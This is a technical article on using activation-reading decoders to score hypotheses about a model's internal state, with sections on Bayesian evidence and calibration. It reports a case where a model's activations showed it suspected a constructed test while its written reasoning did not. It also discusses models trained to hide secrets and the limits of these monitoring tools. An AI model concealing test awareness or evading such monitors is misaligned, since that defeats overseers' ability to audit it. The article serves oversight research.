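# Likelihood Scores as Evidence for Natural-Language Hypotheses About Model Activations

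## How a decoder scores a written hypothesis about an activation

A decoder is a language model trained to read another model's activations, which are its internal numbers. A researcher gives the decoder a hypothesis about the other model, such as "The model thinks it is being tested", and the score is the log probability the decoder assigns to that sentence. People who audit AI systems want such scores because a model's written output can leave out things that its internal state contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the AI company Anthropic. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned suspecting a test, but a description generated from its activations included the words "this feels like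 a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. At every token position the stream holds a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ updates the stream like this:

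$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention module, which mostly moves information between token positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a small network that works on each position separately. The vector $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. From here on, an activation is the vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position, and the target model is the model it comes from.

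Each layer adds to the output of the layers before it, so an activation from a middle layer contains what all the earlier layers added. This can include the topic of the text, a prediction of what comes next, or a fact about the user that the model never writes out. But the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own, so a person can't find this information just by reading them.

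Older tools extract one kind of information at a time. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to labelled activations to detect a single property, so each new property needs a new probe. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation and returns single tokens. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts the activation into a prompt for an ordinary language model, which then describes it in words. Barez and colleagues note that an ordinary model was not trained to process foreign vectors inserted partway through its computation, so its description may distort or omit what the vector encodes. Two newer kinds of decoder are trained specifically to describe inserted activations.

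### Activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and fine-tuned a language model, the decoder, to do it. Each training example pairs an activation with a question and a correct answer, which they knew in advance because they had planted it in the target model's prompt. In one example, they instructed the target model to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions a sense of self-assured victory. Fine-tuning adjusts the decoder's weights to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable, given the activation and the question. A decoder score measures this same probability, so these models are well suited to scoring.

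Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and gave the resulting decoders their name. Their mixture has about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation), taken from the data of Pan and colleagues;
- 336,000 yes/no questions built from seven classification datasets, for instance "Is this statement true?";
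- 600,000 passages for context prediction, where the oracle gets activations from a stretch of text and has to produce the tokens just before or just after it.

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text corpus can supply more examples. The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model. For the open models, the oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights.

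The oracle's prompt names the layer, then has one placeholder token for each activation, then the question. The oracle processes this prompt normally until its own layer 1. There it holds a vector $h_i$ at the $i$-th placeholder, and the code adds the target model's activation $v_i$ to it:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing $v_i$ by its own length and multiplying by the length of $h_i$ makes the added vector exactly as long as $h_i$, whichever layer $v_i$ came from. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the placeholder instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at layer 1, but the vectors grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding.

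The oracle therefore receives only the direction of the activation, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) note in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, and loses anything the target model encodes in the vector's length. Accuracy also depends heavily on the layer. When an oracle had to recover a secret word from Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues measured 6% accuracy with activations from halfway through the model's layers and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through, so a low score can reflect a badly chosen layer.

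Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the oracles, hopes they can serve as probes "on demand", so that a researcher can write a question instead of building a labelled dataset. But the company notes that a sufficiently capable oracle might draw conclusions that the target model has not. For example, the target model may have picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. The oracle might combine those clues itself and answer "Irish". A linear probe is much less able to do that.

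### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither questions nor known answers. It has two parts, both built from copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor takes only the description and turns it back into a vector $R(z)$. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction small:

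$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so they begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes short summaries of text snippets cut off at random points. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. In the main loop that follows, the verbalizer samples descriptions for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor converts each description into a vector. Descriptions with a smaller reconstruction error get a higher reward, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write text like them. At the same time, the reconstructor takes a regression step towards the true activations. A penalty on drift in the verbalizer's output distribution helps keep the text readable.

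The warm start alone gives reconstructions that account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training brings this to 60–80%. Nothing in the objective rewards a description for being true, though, and many details are not. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that the passage didn't contain. Themes were right more often than specifics. (The reconstructor offers a way to check a piece of text against the activation, which is a different kind of score from the one described next.)

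A verbalizer is a language model, so it too assigns a probability to any sentence. But it was trained to write four or five snippets in a set style, so it rarely produces a bare sentence like "The model thinks it is being tested". Activation oracles are better suited to scoring such sentences because they were trained on questions with short answers, so the procedure below assumes an activation oracle.

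### Scoring a sentence

When a decoder writes freely, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. Scoring uses the same probabilities but takes the picking away. The auditor supplies the whole sentence. At each step one looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the sentence, forces that token in, and moves on. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the sentence, and its logarithm is the decoder score:

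$$S(s \mid h, q) = \log p(s \mid h, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, h, q)$$

where $s$ is a sentence with tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, $h$ is the activation and $q$ is the question in the prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A sentence that scores one nat lower is about 2.7 times less probable. Scores are zero or below, and closer to zero means more probable.

Suppose the decoder scores "This is a test.", which has five tokens if the full stop counts as one, and gives them log probabilities of -2.5, -0.6, -0.7, -2.1 and -0.1 (invented values). These add up to -6.0 nats, a probability of about 0.25%. Most of the loss comes from "This", where many other openings were possible, and from "test", the only token that carries much of the hypothesis's meaning. The total score doesn't separate these two sources of loss.

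Scoring also takes fairly little compute. All the tokens are known beforehand, so a transformer can compute every term of the sum in a single forward pass, whereas generating text takes one pass per token.

Torrielli and colleagues used the procedure on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to hide one of twenty words. They forced each of the twenty as the oracle's answer, summed the log probabilities of its tokens, and rescaled the results so that the twenty probabilities added up to one. This forced-choice method found the hidden word more often than free writing did on all four oracles. Their candidates were single words, and a comparison of whole sentences would be less controlled because sentences differ from one another in many more ways.

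An auditor might want scores from a decoder partly because its prose answers are often poor. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing oracles output false information and give answers too generic to refute. Torrielli and colleagues cite tests by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In Torrielli and colleagues' own experiments, when the oracle failed to name the hidden word, it often wrote "secret" or "password", frequently borrowing the word from the question.

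A prose description also has no measure of confidence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. An auditor needs a number and a threshold to decide whether to release a model or flag it, or whether to let an output through or hold it back. Auditors also usually start with a list of suspicions, such as that the model has recognised a test, is hiding a skill, or thinks the user is a child. A free description may mention none of these, and the omission is hard to interpret. Scoring gives each suspicion a number at every activation, so the auditor can rank them or follow one through a conversation.

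Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hold that unprompted text is stronger evidence than prompted text, because a question gives the decoder something to guess from. In their example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, though nobody had asked about it. An oracle asked about Russian could have produced a plausible "yes" without using the activation at all. The concern is greater with scoring, where the auditor supplies the answer as well as the question. Scoring also can't reveal anything that isn't on the auditor's list of hypotheses.

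### Three sentences and one activation

All numbers in the following recurring example are invented. A target model is partway through a programming task. An auditor takes one of its activations, asks an activation oracle what the model is thinking about its situation, and scores three sentences as possible answers.

| | Sentence | Tokens | Score (nats) | Probability | Rescaled over the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
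| A | "This is a test." | 5 | -6.0 | 0.25% | 27% |
| B | "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." | 7 | -14.0 | 0.00008% | under 0.01% |
| C | "The user wants help with code." | 7 | -5.0 | 0.67% | 73% |

The last column is forced choice again. It turns each score back into a probability and divides by the total for the list:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B} + e^{S_C}}$$

These percentages are not the probabilities that the hypotheses are true. A (the model has noticed a test, 27%) and B (it suspects a staged evaluation, practically 0%) make almost the same claim, yet their scores differ by 8 nats, a factor of about 3,000. A and C (the model is thinking about helping with code, 73%) can both be true, since a model can register that the user wants help with code and also that the request is a test, but the rescaling forces them to share a single 100%.

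The percentages also depend on which sentences are on the list. The three sentences together have less than 1% of the decoder's probability, and the rest belongs to other things it might have written. If the auditor removes C from the list, A rises from 27% to 99.97%, although the activation, the decoder and A's raw score of -6.0 are unchanged. It is therefore far from clear what event, if any, C's 73% is the probability of.

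## What the score measures: belief in a hypothesis or support from the activation

A decoder trained on questions and answers learns to produce answers like those in its training data. The probability it assigns to a sentence is therefore, at best, the probability that the training data would contain exactly those words as the answer to this question about this activation. Inferring the probability that the sentence is true takes several assumptions. An auditor also has to decide whether they want to measure belief in the hypothesis or the support the activation gives it, because people use "likelihood" for both.

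### Posterior and likelihood

Let $T$ be the hypothesis that the target model suspects a test, $\bar T$ its negation, and $h$ the activation. The posterior $p(T \mid h)$ is the probability of the hypothesis given the activation. The likelihood of $T$, in the statistical sense, is $p(h \mid T)$, the probability of the activation given the hypothesis (strictly a density, since activations are continuous). The decoder score is $\log p(s \mid h, q)$, where $s$ is the sentence stating the hypothesis. It has the form of a posterior because it conditions on the activation. Machine learning researchers often call it a log likelihood because they treat the text as the data and the decoder's weights as the hypothesis. That usage is correct, but it refers to a different hypothesis from the one the sentence states.

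Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. In odds form it is

$$\frac{p(T \mid h)}{p(\bar T \mid h)} = \frac{p(T)}{p(\bar T)} \times \frac{p(h \mid T)}{p(h \mid \bar T)}$$

so the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target model suspects a test in 1% of its coding conversations, and that an activation like $h$ is 20 times more probable when it does. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 20 to 99, which is a probability of 17%. The activation strongly favours $T$, and $T$ is still probably false.

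The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1965 that the likelihood ratio alone determines which hypothesis the data support. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (Vieland 2016) paraphrases this law of likelihood as saying that data support one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio for the first over the second exceeds 1. By that standard the activation supports $T$, whatever the prior. The statistician Richard Royall later built an approach on the law, and separated how to interpret data as evidence from what to believe and what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* lists Royall among the likelihoodists, who want statisticians to compare hypotheses only by ratios of completely objective likelihoods. It would be hard for a decoder to meet that condition, because its probabilities depend on who trained it and on what data.

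Hacking himself later turned against the law. In one of his examples, enemy tanks have serial numbers starting at 1, and the first tank captured is number 500. The hypothesis that the enemy built exactly 500 tanks has the highest likelihood, because any larger total makes drawing number 500 less probable, but hardly anyone would believe it. Hacking also objected that a given likelihood ratio does not represent the same strength of evidence in every application. Vieland accepts this objection but thinks that suitable calibration can solve the problem. If Hacking was right, even an auditor with exact likelihood ratios couldn't assume that a ratio of 20 is equally strong evidence on two different questions.

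I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, used the logarithm of the ratio and called it the weight of evidence. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, considers the topic almost as important as probability itself. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(T \mid h)}{p(\bar T \mid h)} = \log\frac{p(T)}{p(\bar T)} + W, \qquad W = \log\frac{p(h \mid T)}{p(h \mid \bar T)}$$

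In the example, the prior contributes -4.6 nats and the activation +3.0, for a total of -1.6. A decoder score is like this total because it combines how likely the sentence was without the activation with how much the activation changed that. In the recurring example, "This is a test." scores -6.0. If the decoder would give the sentence -12.0 without the activation, then the activation raised the score by 6.0, but if it would give -3.0, then the activation lowered it by 3.0. Subtracting the score without the activation isolates the activation's contribution, which is the idea behind pointwise mutual information.

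An auditor deciding whether to release a model needs the posterior, with a prior that fits the conversations the model will have. The auditor needs the weight of evidence to find out whether this activation is informative. The raw score includes a prior from the decoder's training data, so it is neither of these.

### Four premises

There is still a reasonable argument that a high score is evidence for a hypothesis. It has four premises:

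1. Training by cross-entropy drives the decoder towards the conditional frequencies of its training data.
2. The activations under audit resemble the training activations.
3. The training answers were true of the activations, and not just of the prompts that produced them.
4. The probability of the sentence stands for the probability of the proposition it expresses.

If all four hold, the score approximates the log posterior of the hypothesis, for a prior taken from the training data.

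Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the training answers. Take a group of training examples that the decoder can't tell apart, and suppose that 70% of them have the answer "Yes" and 30% the answer "No". A decoder that gives "Yes" the probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

on this group. The loss is smallest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61 nats. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39 nats, so overconfidence is expensive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the general case: supervised training minimises a divergence from the empirical distribution of the training set.

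The weakness of this premise is that its guarantee applies only at the optimum. An activation has thousands of coordinates and almost never occurs twice, so the decoder has no group of identical cases whose answer frequencies it could match. It has to generalise from similar activations, and it can also lower its loss by memorising answers. The decoder may also have learned the frequencies of the wrong task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles first to reproduce the text before an activation, using two or three million examples, and then to answer questions. In one evaluation, these oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

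The second premise is hard to defend in an audit, where the interesting cases are by definition unusual. Karvonen and colleagues took their training activations from target models before any fine-tuning, then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, a setting they call far out of distribution. The oracles recovered some of the secrets, so their skill partly carries over. But a low training loss doesn't constrain an oracle's probabilities on unfamiliar activations, and small training choices can matter a lot there. One oracle, trained only on questions about system prompts, was tested on naming the gender a target model assumed its user had. It was right 91% of the time with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

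Base rates can differ even when the activations look alike. Suppose "yes" was the right answer for half of the training examples that asked about tests. A perfectly trained decoder would then give "yes" a probability of 95% for the activation above, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. The correct probability in the auditor's conversations is 17%, because suspicion is rare there.

The way researchers make the training data casts doubt on the third premise. Barez and colleagues explain that, for the LatentQA dataset, an off-the-shelf language model writes both the prompt for the target model and the question with its answer, so the answer describes the prompt. If the prompt tells the target model to act like a pirate, the answer mentions a pirate, whether or not the model was following the instruction at the token where the researchers recorded the activation. The yes/no questions have a similar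 problem. The label for "Is this statement true?" records whether the statement is actually true, which the target model may have got wrong.

A decoder can reach a low loss by recovering the input text from the activation and answering the question from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B the input text and a factual question, but no activations. It answered 64% correctly on average, the same as a LatentQA-trained decoder that read the activations. They also taught a decoder the biographies of invented people and gave it activations from a target model that had never encountered them. The decoder still named the right favourite food 45% of the time. The target model could not have supplied this knowledge, and with at most ten possible foods, guessing explains only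 part of the result.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the reverse of this test, in which the target models had learned the biographies and the oracles had not. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle. This accuracy is low, but it has to come from the activations. So the premise is partly true. A decoder's output combines what the target model represents with what the decoder can infer on its own, and a score doesn't show how much comes from each.

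As for the fourth premise, people can word a proposition in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only part of the proposition's total probability. For this reason, Torrielli and colleagues expected the probability of a single wording to be too low as a measure of confidence. Several true answers to the same question can also compete for probability, as the sentences about code and about a test do in the recurring example. A yes/no question reduces this second problem, because "Yes" and "No" can't both be right.

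### What reinforcement learning does to a verbalizer's probabilities

The first premise is at least approximately right for an activation oracle, and for an NLA verbalizer after its warm start. It stops holding for the verbalizer once reinforcement learning begins, because the reward then comes from the reconstructor and there is no set of correct answers whose frequencies the verbalizer could match.

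Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, write the reward for a description $z$ as $r(h,z) = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$, the reconstruction error with its sign reversed. The drift penalty compares the verbalizer with its warm-start version, known as the reference policy $\pi_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a given activation, the verbalizer $\pi$ should maximise

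$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[r(h,z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where the developer chooses $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward. With the penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(z \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_0(z \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,z)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

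$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(h) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The difference between the scores of two descriptions is therefore

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(z_1 \mid h)}{\pi^*(z_2 \mid h)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(z_1 \mid h)}{\pi_0(z_2 \mid h)} + \frac{r(h,z_1) - r(h,z_2)}{\beta}$$

The choice of $\beta$ can greatly change how strongly the score favors one description over another. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the reward $-2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. The reward ranges from 0 for a perfect match to -4 for the opposite direction. Suppose two descriptions are equally probable under the reference policy and their reconstructions have cosines of 0.90 and 0.85, which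 give rewards of -0.20 and -0.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, their scores differ by 1 nat, a factor of 2.7. With the same activation, descriptions and reconstructions but $\beta = 0.01$, the scores differ by 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

Real training stops before the optimum, which adds further settings of this kind. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance, so the stopping point can have the same effect as $\beta$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took the logarithm of the verbalizer's reward, which again changes the gaps between scores.

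Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. For an NLA the squared error even has a suitable form. If the reconstructor's errors were Gaussian and independent, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, then

$$\log p(h \mid z) = -\frac{\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

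and $r/\beta$ would be a genuine log likelihood (up to the constant) exactly when $\beta = 2\sigma^2$. But developers use the penalty to keep descriptions readable, and have no particular reason to land on that value. If $\beta$ is too large, the verbalizer updates too little on the activation, and if it is too small, it treats a slightly better reconstruction as near-proof.

The Bayesian reading also needs a prior that doesn't depend on the evidence, and an NLA doesn't have one. After the warm start, the reference policy $\pi_0(z \mid h)$ takes the activation as an input, so multiplying it by a likelihood for the same activation counts the evidence twice. In the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of 20 moved the probability of a suspected test from 1% to 17%. Applying the same ratio again gives odds of 400 to 99, or 80%. A proper update would need a reference policy that writes descriptions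 without access to the activation.

When two descriptions get about the same reward, the reference policy determines which is more probable, and it can favour false ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the resulting NLA's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. On three open models, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved.

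The reward does correct some problems. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 iterations. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False details that vary with the activation can help the reconstructor, and the reward does not remove them.

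### Three kinds of claim

The sentence "The model thinks it is being tested" can be a claim about the input, about what the model represents, or about why it behaves as it does, and different evidence is relevant to each claim.

| Subject of the claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The conversation contains signs of a staged test. | Read the conversation. |
| Representation | The model represents the conversation as a test. | Make the conversation more or less test-like, and see whether the decoder's output changes accordingly. |
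| Cause of behaviour | The model declined because it took the conversation for a test. | Remove the suspicion, and see whether the model still declines. |

Decoder scores are best supported for claims about the input, since most training answers describe the input. Published error rates also mostly concern these claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their analysis of false claims in descriptions covers only claims about the text, not those about the model's cognition.

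Their main evidence for claims about representation comes from manipulations. They compared test transcripts with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The share of NLA descriptions that mentioned a test generally changed in the expected direction. They don't treat this share as a probability, so a measured awareness of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) adds that an activation encoding only that a prompt looks artificial, or has the format of a benchmark, would change under the same manipulations. The evidence therefore shows that the model represents something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this is a belief about being tested.

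Claims about causes are even harder to support. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that places an activation near words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, so the second could be false without reducing the reward. They contrast this with an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap would have left the answer unchanged.

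*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes a test of a causal claim of this sort. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, then one question with the square on a wrong option. When the model got that last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran the model again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge had to determine whether it had from an NLA description alone. The judge's results improved early in training and then leveled off, and none of the changes that made the NLA better on most other tests helped here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. If so, no method of scoring sentences can recover that information, and an auditor with a causal hypothesis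 has to change the prompt and run the model again.

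## Calibration, discrimination and comparability

Suppose an auditor has a score of -6.0 nats for one claim and -8.0 for another. If the scores were calibrated, the auditor could tell how often claims with similar scores are true. If they were comparable, a two-nat gap would mean the same thing whichever sentences, activations, questions and layers the scores came from. Neither property guarantees discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones.

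### What calibration requires

Calibration applies to confidences between 0 and 1, so the auditor first has to turn the decoder score into one. Exponentiating it won't do, because that gives the probability of one particular wording. The auditor can use forced choice, ask a yes/no question, or fit a conversion on labelled examples. Call the resulting confidence $c$, and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The confidences are calibrated if

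$$P_r(y = 1 \mid c) = c$$

for every value of $c$ that the method produces. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use the subscript $r$ for a reference distribution, a model of the cases one expects, because outside simulations nobody knows the true distribution. The same decoder can therefore be calibrated for chat transcripts and badly miscalibrated for coding agents, and a claim that it "is calibrated" is incomplete until someone names the population.

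The calibration condition also refers to the confidence, not the activation, so a method that ignores the activation and always outputs the base rate (the overall share of true claims) is perfectly calibrated.

Comparability requires calibration within each group of claims the auditor wants to compare, not just overall. Suppose a decoder assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 claims about tests and 100 claims about the user's age. If 90 of the claims about tests and 30 of the claims about age are true, then 120 of the 200 are true, and the pooled confidences are perfectly calibrated. But an auditor who treats 60% as equally strong evidence in both groups will greatly underestimate how often the claims about tests are true and overestimate how often the claims about age are.

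### Four metrics and ten answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration in machine learning. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting predictions into $M$ bins of equal width according to their confidence. In each bin $B_m$ one compares the share of true claims, $\bar y_m$, with the average confidence, $\bar c_m$, and then averages the gaps over all $N$ claims:

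$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_m - \bar c_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score and the negative log likelihood (NLL) need no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

The NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Both measure calibration and discrimination together. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a claim given a confidence of 0.001 is true, it adds 6.9 nats to the NLL's sum but just under 1 to the Brier score's. At a confidence of zero, the NLL is infinite. Ferrer and Ramos recommend the NLL for high-stakes uses for this reason.

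AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. With $N_1$ true and $N_0$ false claims,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order matters here, so one can compute AUROC from raw decoder scores in nats.

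Suppose two methods score the same ten claims, four of which are true. The first gives every claim a confidence of 0.40. The second gives each true claim 0.95 and each false one 0.85.

| Method | ECE (ten bins) | Brier | NLL (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.40 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Inflated: 0.95 if true, 0.85 if false | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.16 | 1 |

The constant method has a perfect ECE but can't help the auditor choose between any two claims. The inflated method has a high ECE because six claims with a confidence of 0.85 are all false, yet a threshold of 0.90 correctly separates all ten claims into true and false. ECE also depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, all the inflated confidences fall into the same bin, and the ECE drops from 0.53 to 0.49.

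Ferrer and Ramos argue that people should judge a system's probabilities with proper scoring rules and not use calibration metrics for this at all. The example supports them on ECE, but it also shows that the ranking can depend on whether methods are scored before or after recalibration. Before recalibration, both the Brier score and the NLL rank the useless constant method above the inflated one. Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing a system's NLL by that of a system which always outputs the base rate, and they advise discarding or recalibrating any system whose result is above 1. The inflated method's result is 1.7, and recalibration would make it perfect on these ten claims. An auditor choosing between two decoders should therefore recalibrate both, if labelled examples are available, and then compare their NLLs. Without labelled examples, the auditor has only the raw confidences, and the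 inflated method would give six false alarms at any threshold below 0.85.

### Calibrated likelihood ratios

The calibration of a probability depends on the base rate, so confidences calibrated on data where the model rarely suspects a test will be miscalibrated where it often does. Forensic scientists avoid this problem by calibrating the likelihood ratio instead.

Much of the theory comes from speaker recognition, where software compares two recordings and scores how likely they are to come from the same person. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, observe that in practice one can't interpret these scores directly as log likelihood ratios, even when the software computes them as such. Their definition of a calibrated ratio $r$, for a hypothesis $H_1$ against an alternative $H_2$, is

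$$r = \frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_2)}$$

or in their words, "the LR of the LR is the LR". A reported ratio of 100 has to be 100 times more common in cases where the hypothesis is true than in cases where it is false. This partly answers Hacking's objection to comparing ratios across applications, because once an auditor has calibrated the ratios separately for two questions, a ratio of 100 corresponds to the same relative frequency in both.

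The definition implies a limit on large ratios that an auditor can test. Rearranging it gives $P(r \mid H_1) = r\,P(r \mid H_2)$. The left side sums to 1 over all possible ratios, so the average ratio among false cases must be exactly 1. Ratios of 100 or more can therefore occur in at most 1% of false cases, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 1. An auditor can run a method on many activations known to lack a property. If clearly more than 1% of them get a ratio of at least 100, the method overstates its evidence. The test doesn't require positive examples, which are usually harder to find.

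One can get a calibrated ratio from a raw score by treating the score itself as the evidence. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) describes the procedure for a criminal trial. The expert runs the same software on a database of labelled pairs of recordings similar to those in the case, and examines how often each score occurs for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. As an invented example for a decoder, suppose an auditor has 1,000 activations where the target model suspects a test and 1,000 where it doesn't. The sentence "This is a test." scores between -6.5 and -5.5 on 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. A score of -6.0 then has a likelihood ratio of 20, or 3.0 nats. The size of the raw score is used only to select which cases to count.

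The ratio stays valid when the base rate changes, as long as the score distributions for true cases and for false cases each stay the same. Its reliability depends on how closely the database matches the case.

Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed the standard metric for such ratios, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,H_1}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{r_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j:\,H_2}\log_2(1+r_j)\right]$$

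The first sum runs over the $N_1$ cases where the hypothesis is true and the second over the $N_2$ cases where it is false. For a false hypothesis, a ratio of 100 adds a penalty of 6.7 bits and a ratio of 2 adds 1.6, while a ratio of 100 for a true hypothesis adds only 0.01. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. The formula is the NLL in bits, assuming even prior odds. Brümmer and du Preez show that it can also be read as an expected cost over a range of applications, so its use isn't limited to even odds.

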